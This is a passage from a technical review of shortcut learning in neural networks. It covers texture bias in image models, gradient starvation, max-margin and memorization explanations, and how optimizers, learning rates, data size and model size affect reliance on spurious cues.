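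"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" traces much of the texture preference to *data augmentation*, which alters training pictures to add variety. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, some covering only 8% of a picture. A crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but little of its outline, so random cropping makes shape less predictive. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%. Random crops that kept at least 64% of the picture, together with strong colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

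### Did the test favour texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original pictures gave texture an unfair advantage. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

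Background size matters for the same reason as circle size in the pictures used by Hermann and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, in which networks chose shape more often as the background texture faded. The original test therefore measures both a preference for texture and a preference for whatever covers more pixels.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs instead of making cues conflict. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the whole object, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

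| Viewer | Whole shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. The results for the basic ResNet-50 fit this conclusion. It kept 79.5% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed from the images, but only 27.6% when local shapes were disrupted.

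However, by the study's own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces. The columns are therefore better for comparing people with networks on the same alteration than for comparing texture with shape within one network. A network that loses little accuracy under the filter may still prefer texture, since it might use shape only when texture is missing.

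*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the original score for using only the answers that match one of the two cues. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from their full list of labels, they correctly named the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so the score ignores most of their answers. People also often disagreed about the textures.

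Kim and colleagues made new pictures that show a shape or a texture as purely as possible, and scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label among all labels. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. They chose ten classes that people recognize by shape and ten that people recognize by texture, so the near-even result may not hold for other classes. The test measures how well a network recognizes each cue on its own, not which cue it follows when the two conflict.

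The same ResNet-50 could produce all three sets of results. It may recognize both cues, lose little accuracy when a filter smooths the texture, and still follow the texture when the texture fills the picture and contradicts the shape. Only the conflict test shows what a network does when a shortcut and a core cue disagree, but a fair version has to make the two cues equally visible.

### Where current models stand

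Newer image models often choose shape more than the original CNNs did. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original conflict pictures to models that answer questions about images. Most chose the shape 53% to 74% of the time, well above ResNet-50 but below people. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in two families of large image models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, on their newer test.

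In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image classifiers still relied mostly on texture when tested on a small set of pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Training them with guidance from language made them rely more on shape.

This change doesn't require a different architecture or a larger model. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurry, faded and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, as a child's vision does. In the version most focused on shape, the shape score rose from 0.34 to 0.90. Another version reached 0.70 and also improved accuracy on ordinary pictures from 62.99% to 65.03%. Contrast had the largest effect. Changing it alone gave a score of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for changing blur alone. The order of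 training also mattered, since presenting the same kinds of pictures in a random order worked less well.

These scores come from the original conflict pictures, which have textured backgrounds. A high score does not mean that a network recognizes whole objects as people do. *Visual anagrams* rearrange the parts of a picture to form a different object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks this way and found that their preference for shape over texture did not fully explain how well they recognized the overall arrangement.

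Current open models also differ on related cues. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Fine detail is not the same as texture, but the results show that a recent model can still fail to follow a cue that most people follow.

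## How gradient descent comes to rely on a shortcut

A network may learn the background before the bird because the background is easier to extract, but it could still stop relying on the background later. In Waterbirds, the type of bird determines the label, and 240 training photographs show a bird against the background usually paired with the other type. Whether these photographs reduce the network's reliance on the background depends on which examples still influence training once the network classifies most of the training set correctly.

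### Fitted examples lose their influence

Most classifiers are trained with the *logistic loss*, or with its version for several classes, *cross-entropy*. If the label y is 1 or −1 and the network outputs f(x), the example's margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right. The loss is

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

and its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m). An example's pull on the weights is proportional to this slope. The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the network gets badly wrong, with a margin of −5, has a slope of 0.993.

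In the earlier linear model, webbed feet always agree with a water cue twice as large, and here the weights start at zero. If the feet were the only cue, their weight would reach 4.57 after 100 units of training time (the number of steps times the step size). With the water cue present, the weight on the feet reaches only 1.24 in the same time, while the weight on the water reaches 2.48. The water cue raises the margin quickly, which shrinks the slope of the loss, so the weight on the feet grows more slowly.

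Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation* and found that common features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks, whose neural tangent kernel stays fixed, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

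They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units and two crescent-shaped classes of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, several standard methods of reducing overfitting, and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

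Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, adds a penalty proportional to f(x)² to the loss, which discourages very confident outputs. They tested it on celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training set. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 classified 40.4% of the worst group correctly. A version of the penalty tuned separately for each class raised this to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

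A second test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images and in 10% of the test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. This is weaker evidence about starvation, because wrong labels made shape less reliable than colour during training, so ordinary training would follow colour even without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the test environment. Their follow-up, which removed the digits and left only the colour, is more informative. Both networks still followed the colour, but the penalized network was much less confident. It had learned both colour and shape, and shape could outweigh colour when the two conflicted.

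### Where training ends up

Starvation explains why the network stops learning about birds from the majority examples. It does not explain the effect of the minority examples, because a duck misclassified as a landbird keeps a slope close to 1. Its margin still has to rise, and the core feature could raise it.

If some set of weights in a linear model classifies every training example correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling those weights up always reduces it further. During gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of the *max-margin solution*. Of all the weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this solution has the smallest sum of squares, or *squared norm*. Gradient descent therefore favors the way of fitting the data that needs the smallest squared norm.

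Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why this solution would use a shortcut when the core feature determines the label. In the simplest model of Waterbirds, it does not. Let the bird contribute u to the margin of every photograph, and let the background contribute v in the majority groups and −v in the minority groups. The margins u + v and u − v must both be at least 1. The smallest values that satisfy both constraints are u = 1 and v = 0, even if the background is misleading in only one photograph in a million. They traced the failures of real training to two properties of the data that this model leaves out.

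### Geometric skew

Some birds are harder to recognize than others, and a large group is more likely to include very hard ones. Suppose the hardest majority bird has a core value of only 0.2, while all the minority birds have a core value of 1. A rule that uses only the bird needs a weight of 5 to give the hard bird a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 25. A rule with weight 1.67 on the bird and 0.67 on the background also gives every training photograph a margin of at least 1, and its squared norm is about 3.2. This second rule is the max-margin solution. It misclassifies a hard bird on the wrong background, whose margin is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

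Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. They measured it on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and found that the norm needed to separate the classes grows with the number of training examples. Fitting a small minority through the core feature is therefore much cheaper than fitting everyone that way. Let r be the norm needed for the minority alone divided by the norm needed for the whole set. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

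1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less. With r = 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11. The formula also accounts for the effect of the correlation's strength, since a stronger correlation leaves a smaller minority and therefore a smaller r. In the digit experiment, accuracy with the shortcut reversed fell steadily as the correlation in the training set rose.

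### Statistical skew

The other failure occurs before training reaches its end point. At the start, all examples have about the same slope, so the first steps follow the average of the data. If the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs, these steps increase the background's weight 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as fast as the bird's. Later steps have to undo this, but by then the slopes are small.

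We can see this in the simple model where the max-margin solution ignores the background. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins, the weight on the background rises to about 1.47 and stays there. The background becomes relatively less important only because the weight on the bird keeps growing. The background's weight is still a quarter of the bird's after about 800 units of training time, and a tenth after about 5.7 million. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this ratio falls only as fast as 1/ln t in all such tasks without a geometric skew, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They call this effect the *statistical skew*.

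To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of each image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the max-margin solution stays the same, but a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. Those tests varied the shortcut's size as well as its correlation with the label. This matters because, in the simple model, the leftover weight on the background causes no errors as long as the background looks the way it did in training, since the weight on the bird soon exceeds it.

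Both results concern tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately made easy, with a core feature that always predicts the label correctly and a shortcut that takes two values. In these tasks, linear models do not rely on the shortcut when neither skew is present. Models can fail in other ways when the tasks are harder or the networks are deeper.

### Memorizing the exceptions

A network can also raise the margin of a misclassified duck by memorizing that photograph. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed how this option lets a shortcut survive. Each of their examples has a label y of 1 or −1 and a shortcut z that equals y 90% of the time. The input is

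x = (Bz, y, noise),

where B sets the size of the shortcut and the noise consists of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1. The second entry is a perfect core feature.

A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples, with B = 10 and 300 entries in all, classified every training example correctly. Its final loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck. On test examples whose shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly, but only about 30% of new minority examples.

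Their theorem applies to the max-margin solution when the minority is less than a tenth of the training set, the noise has many more dimensions than there are minority examples, and the shortcut is large enough. Under these conditions, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature does, and accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

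An idealized case shows why. Take B = 10, 300 noise dimensions and 10 minority examples, and treat the noise vectors of different examples as orthogonal, so that memorizing one example leaves the others alone. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1 and so a squared norm of 1. Now let the core feature contribute c to each margin and the shortcut 1 − c. Majority examples then have a margin of exactly 1. Minority examples have a margin of c − (1 − c), so each needs another 2(1 − c) from memorized noise. A noise vector has squared length of about 300, so adding an amount a to one example's margin costs only a²/300. The total is

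c² + (1 − c)²/100 + 10 × [2(1 − c)]²/300 ≈ c² + 0.143(1 − c)²,

which is smallest at c ≈ 0.125.

| Rule | Margin, training majority | Margin, training minority | Average margin, new minority | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly shortcut, plus memorized noise | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.125 |

The second rule fits the training set as well as the first, and the quantity that the max-margin preference minimizes is an eighth as large for it. The preference therefore selects the second rule, which would get only about 1% of new minority examples right because memorized noise does not carry over to them. Researchers often credit this same preference for good generalization.

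This calculation explains the theorem better than it explains the experiment, which had about 100 minority examples. With 100 such examples, the penalty for memorizing noise is ten times as large, c rises to about 0.57, and the core feature outweighs the shortcut. Real noise vectors also aren't orthogonal, which makes memorization even harder. Unfinished training may account for much of the reported failure. With B = 10, the shortcut's contribution initially grows about 80 times as fast as the core feature's, and, as the statistical skew shows, logistic training corrects such an early imbalance slowly.

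### Asking for equal margins

A max-margin solution only requires the smallest margin to reach 1, so the rest can differ by any amount. Puli and colleagues propose favouring equal margins instead. They prove that when their data has more examples than the model has weights, the only linear rules that give every training example exactly the same margin are those that use the core feature alone. The noise cannot correct the margins of so many examples at once.

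They designed several losses to encourage this and named the approach *MARG-CTRL*, for margin control. Each loss falls as the margin rises to a threshold, then increases again. One version uses the logistic loss up to a threshold u and replaces any larger margin m with 2u − m. If u is 2, a margin of 3 counts as 1, so becoming more confident about easy examples beyond the threshold raises the loss. Spectral decoupling also belongs to this family.

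The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent, averaged over two random seeds. *Just Train Twice*, the comparison method, trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The ranges cover four margin-control losses.

| Group labels available for tuning? | Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary training | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
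| Yes | Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 |
| Yes | Margin control | 75.9–80.5 | 79.4–82.8 | 67.8–69.9 |
| No | Ordinary training | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| No | Just Train Twice | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| No | Margin control | 74.5–78.7 | 70.3–76.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

Margin control helped on all three datasets, especially where the lack of group labels hurt ordinary training most. But the proof that equal margins force a model to use the core feature does not cover these networks, because they were large enough to fit their training sets in many ways.

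We also can't tell from the success of spectral decoupling which theory is right. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty works even on their linear data, which violate an assumption behind the starvation theorem, and they attribute its success to more equal margins. The two accounts are compatible in practice, since a network that gains little from extra confidence on the majority will also have more equal margins.

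### A shortcut that wins without memorization

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, gave the network new examples at every step so that it could not memorize them. The core feature is XOR, meaning that the label depends on whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, are different. Neither input predicts the label on its own, and no straight line separates the classes. A third input is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a small share λ of examples. The other inputs are random. The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once.

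Training goes through three phases. In some hidden units, the incoming weight on the shortcut and the unit's outgoing weight start with opposite signs, and the first phase, which is very short, gives them the same sign. In the second phase, each step increases the shortcut's weight in proportion to its current size, so it grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in this phase, but they start it smaller than the shortcut's weight by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. By the end of the second phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut.

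The third phase lasts for most of training. Large margins on the majority slow the growth of the shortcut, but they also remove most of the gradient that would have strengthened XOR. This is gradient starvation in a network whose features change during training, a case the earlier theorem for very wide networks did not cover.

The main theorem describes the network after roughly as many steps as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As the number of inputs, d, grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. The theorem covers only this stage of training, so the network might still stop relying on the shortcut later. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority must shrink towards zero as d grows.

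The reason for this condition is clearest when the gradients on the shortcut balance. Suppose the network uses only the shortcut, and the minority share λ is 5%. Its confidence stops growing when the margin is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 on majority examples and −2.9 on minority ones. The slope of the loss is then 0.05 for each majority example and 0.95 for each minority example, so the two groups' gradients on the shortcut cancel. Their gradients towards XOR add up instead, because XOR gives the correct label in both groups. The average slope is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. At λ = 0.1%, it would be only 0.002. A minority of constant size therefore slows the learning of XOR without stopping it, but almost no gradient towards XOR remains if the minority share shrinks towards zero.

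LaBonte and Muthukumar have weaker evidence for what happens when λ stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the shortcut's weights grew, then shrank, and several hidden units switched to XOR after about 500 steps. The network ended up with separate groups of units for XOR and for the shortcut, and never fully lost the shortcut. There is still no proof for the whole network, but they analysed a single idealized hidden unit and derived the time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this time is about 22 times as long for λ = 0.1% as for λ = 5%, according to their formula.

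### Why linear networks sometimes escape

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks showed little bias towards the more available cue, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear model relied heavily on a larger but less reliable cue. The two studies differ more in their data than in their models.

In the data that Hermann and colleagues generated, two hidden cues determined the whole input, so a linear network had no noise it could use to memorize exceptions. Both cues were also wrong for some examples, so no linear rule could fit everything. The logistic loss therefore had a minimum, as squared error does, and enlarging a cue only reduced the weight it needed. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature was always right, so the logistic loss had no minimum, and 298 noise dimensions let the model fit the exceptions separately. The choice of loss matters here because the logistic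 loss leads the weights towards the max-margin solution.

Noise is probably the difference that matters most. Without it, the data of Puli and colleagues contain only the four combinations of label and shortcut, and the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut whatever its size. Sample size also matters, because the model has to memorize each additional minority example separately. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in their main experiments to estimate the influence of two cues, while Puli and colleagues used 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions. Restricting a model to linear rules therefore protects it from the shortcut only if the restriction also prevents it from memorizing exceptions.

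### Adam against stochastic gradient descent

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weak cue gets small steps. *Adam*, the default optimizer for much of deep learning, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, which should weaken starvation. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, SGD moves the first 100 times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally far.

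Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved a version of this for a two-layer network. One class of points formed a single cluster and the other formed two, so a straight boundary worked fairly well but a bent one worked best. Gradient descent learned the straight boundary, which used one coordinate, while a simplified Adam without running averages learned a bent one that used both coordinates. The table gives their results on images, in percent.

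| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped | 66.6 | 86 |
| Digit above a vehicle, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit above a vehicle, worst group, after retraining only the last layer | 71.0 | 84.7 |

In the images of digits and vehicles, the vehicle always indicated the label and the digit did so 95% of the time. Adam's 14.2% is still a failure, so it weakened the preference for the digit without removing it. The last row suggests that both networks had learned more about vehicles than their answers showed. Adam also did better on the worst groups in Waterbirds and three other standard datasets. But when Pezeshki and colleagues tried it on their crescents, the boundary still ignored one coordinate.

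### Muon learns cues at the same rate

The newer optimizer *Muon*, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, goes further. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a combination of independent directions and gives them all the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares it with SGD in linear networks. In these networks, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, starting with the strongest. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first.

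Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether this reduces reliance on shortcuts depends on which cue is stronger. They added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position indicated the digit. When the pixel was fairly dim, the digit's shape was the stronger cue. SGD relied on the shape for longer, while Muon picked up the pixel early and reached a lower peak accuracy on digits without it. When they made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger cue, and Muon did better than SGD.

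A preference for strong cues thus helps when the core feature is the strong one. This is direct evidence that weakening the preference makes generalization worse where easy cues do not tend to fail elsewhere.

The equal rates also hurt generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on only 14 of the 49 pairings in a task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing one simple rule. SGD learned the shared rule and did well on the other 35 pairings. The simplified Muon fit the 14 training pairings perfectly but did poorly on the rest.

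### Large learning rates

The learning rate can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained many networks at different learning rates, up to rates at which training broke down. Larger rates generally made networks rely less on shortcuts. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates, in percent, on test images where the shortcut no longer indicated the label. "Two digits" means images with a core digit on the left and a brighter shortcut digit on the right.

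| Images | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Coloured digits | ResNet18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Two digits | Fully connected | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Two digits | ResNet50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |

The learning rate had little effect on shortcut reliance in the fully connected networks but a very large effect in the ResNets. Measured reliance can therefore depend as much on the training settings as on the architecture.

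Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect by the same property of the logistic loss that causes starvation. Early in training, a network that follows the shortcut is right about the majority and wrong about the minority. Large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme. Suppose 5% of examples are in the minority, and the margins are 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The minority then accounts for about 18% of the total loss. If the outputs become five times as large, its share rises to about 98%. The minority then mostly determines the next large step, which can undo the weights that carry the shortcut. With small steps, the network has time to keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. The explanation is supported by their finding that the networks in which the minority came to dominate the loss most strongly also had the highest test accuracy, but this is a correlation, and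 other effects of large steps could contribute to it.

Puli and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that large steps keep the margins small and roughly equal. When they changed the learning rate and weight penalty on the photographs labelled by hair colour, worst-group accuracy improved by more than 20 points, and their best network had similar losses on the majority and the minority. Barsbey and colleagues checked this explanation on two other datasets and found that the average losses of the two groups were closer to equal at low learning rates, not high ones. The difference was slight for coloured digits but large for images with two digits. The two papers' results come from different stages of training, though. Barsbey and colleagues trained until the network made no errors on the training set, while the best network of Puli and colleagues came from the 13th pass through the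 data, when its loss was still about 0.4.

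## How data, model size and architecture change reliance on shortcuts

A different optimizer or learning rate changes which rule a network prefers but not which rules it can represent. A larger network or a different architecture can change both. If weak restriction bias caused shortcuts, the least restricted networks should rely on them most, but in experiments they do so only under particular conditions. More data should also end the reliance on shortcuts, since data can overcome a preference, but this too happens only under particular conditions.

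### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which rule a network will learn by calculating which one gives the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, the cost of a rule is

total cost = L + N × e,

where L is the rule's description length in bits, and e is the average number of bits per label that it needs beyond what the best possible predictor would need. The first part is a fixed cost, while the second grows with every example. If the core feature settles the label, a shortcut that is right 95% of the time has an e of about 0.29.

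Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits plus 0.30 bits per example, the core rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per example, and a rule that uses every available cue takes 5,000 bits regardless of the number of examples. The table gives the totals.

| Training examples | Shortcut rule | Core rule | Every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 5,000 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
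| 80,000 | 24,100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 |

The core rule gives the shortest total description of the rule and the labels only between 3,600 and 80,000 examples. With fewer examples, it doesn't save enough bits on the labels to make up for its longer description. With more, the other cues save more bits than they take to describe, because they remove the last 0.05 bits per label.

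The upper limit exists only if those other cues carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, as the hospital did for pneumonia. If the core feature fully determines the label, adding data never shifts the preference away from it. The lower limit exists because the shortcut has exceptions. If the shortcut matched every label, its e would be zero, and the core rule would never give a shorter code, however much of this data was added. A very strong shortcut can remove the useful range. If the shortcut rule needed only 0.06 bits per example, it would give the shortest code up to about 82,000 examples, and the rule that uses every cue would then replace it directly.

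### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions by training a small fully connected network to sort images of handwritten digits into "below 5" and "5 or above". To estimate L for a cue, they trained networks on more and more images in which only that cue predicted the label. They then added up the extra bits that the partly trained networks needed to encode new labels, compared with a fully trained one. By this measure, a cue is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

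In one experiment with images of coloured digits, the digit always indicated the correct label, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on the colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many.

The other experiment tested the upper limit. Some labels were wrong, so the digit predicted the label at most 85% of the time. Images came in two equally common kinds. Red meant "5 or above" in one kind and "below 5" in the other, so colour alone was useless. A pattern of pixels along the edge showed which kind an image was. Pattern and colour together gave the label exactly, but the network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, then less with more data as they learned the patterns.

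The researchers varied the noise in the cues and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which the networks switched cues. This strongly supports the predictions, because the researchers estimated L for each cue without looking at which cue the networks chose when several were available. However, the networks switched gradually, while the calculation predicts a sudden switch because it compares only rules that use separate cues. Estimating L also takes many training runs from scratch, so the researchers used only small networks and simple images, and it is unclear how well the predictions apply to larger networks.

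### The exceptions matter more than the number of examples

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own texture, laid the textures over the photographs, and varied how often the texture matched the object. They trained some networks from scratch. In other tests, they trained only a simple classifier on fixed features, most of which came from pretrained networks. The table shows the percentage of times each model followed the object or the texture when the two conflicted.

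| Texture matches object in training | Fixed features: object | Fixed features: texture | From scratch: object | From scratch: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9 | 4.9 | 30.5 | 6.8 |
| 75% | 44.9 | 29.3 | 8.8 | 74.7 |
| 100% | 11.4 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 100 |

The middle row is relevant to the premise that the training data barely distinguish the two rules, because a quarter of the training photographs contradicted the texture. The networks trained from scratch still followed the texture about three times out of four. But these networks were poor at recognizing objects, getting only 30.5% right when the texture was useless. For them, a texture that is right 75% of the time is the better cue. The classifiers on fixed features had better information about the objects, and they followed the texture much less often.

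The order in which a network sees data also affects its reliance on shortcuts. Park and colleagues started with networks trained on textures that did not predict the label, then trained them further on photographs in which texture strongly predicted it. The share of conflicting photographs that the networks classified by texture rose from 6.8% to 82.7% after one pass through the new data, and to 100% after 48 passes. A network that has learned from varied data can therefore pick up a shortcut quickly when trained further on a narrower dataset.

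### Why larger networks did worse on minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger models rely more on shortcuts. In training, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups counted equally. With these weights, the background in Waterbirds no longer helps predict the label, nor does gender in photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour.

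For the celebrity photos, they trained a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they fed features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 into 1 to 10,000 random ReLU units and trained only the last layer. The table gives error rates on the worst group, in percent.

| Images | Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Width 1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| Celebrities | Wide enough to fit everything | 0 | over 60 |
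| Waterbirds | 90 random units | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Enough units to fit everything | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average test error improved with size, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a large model fits the data in the way that requires memorizing the fewest examples. In their simulation, each of 3,000 examples had 100 noisy core inputs, whose average gave the right label about 84% of the time. Another 100 inputs revealed the shortcut almost perfectly, and the shortcut matched the label in 90% of examples. A model that relied on the core inputs would have to memorize about 480 exceptions, while one that relied on the shortcut would have to memorize only 300. The large models used the shortcut, and their worst-group error was around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. With groups of equal size,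 a model that relied on the shortcut would have to memorize 1,500 examples, and larger models did better than small ones.

Giving minority groups extra weight in the loss forces a small model towards the core feature, because it can't memorize the examples where the shortcut fails. Once a model can fit every example, training leads towards the max-margin solution, which is the same with or without the extra weight.

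*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives more direct evidence of memorization. It identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect a network's accuracy on minority training examples but barely affect its accuracy on the majority. The information these neurons store does not generalize to new minority examples.

Discarding majority examples should help if the number of exceptions is what matters, and it did. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group of celebrity photos to the size of the smallest group, so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the smallest network, which was trained on all the data with weighted examples.

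Larger models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when trained with the weighted loss. With ordinary training, both did badly on that group. Using a small model did not prevent reliance on the shortcut by itself, but it allowed the loss weights to have an effect.

### Later results on size

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied how size affects several families of image networks and the language model BERT under ordinary training. Larger networks never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, but pretrained networks did on two of the four tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made no clear difference on the two tasks that used photographs of celebrities.

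LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, traced some of the conflicting results to how researchers balance the *classes*, which they can do without knowing the shortcut. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable form of balancing, larger models did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable form, larger models did the same or worse.

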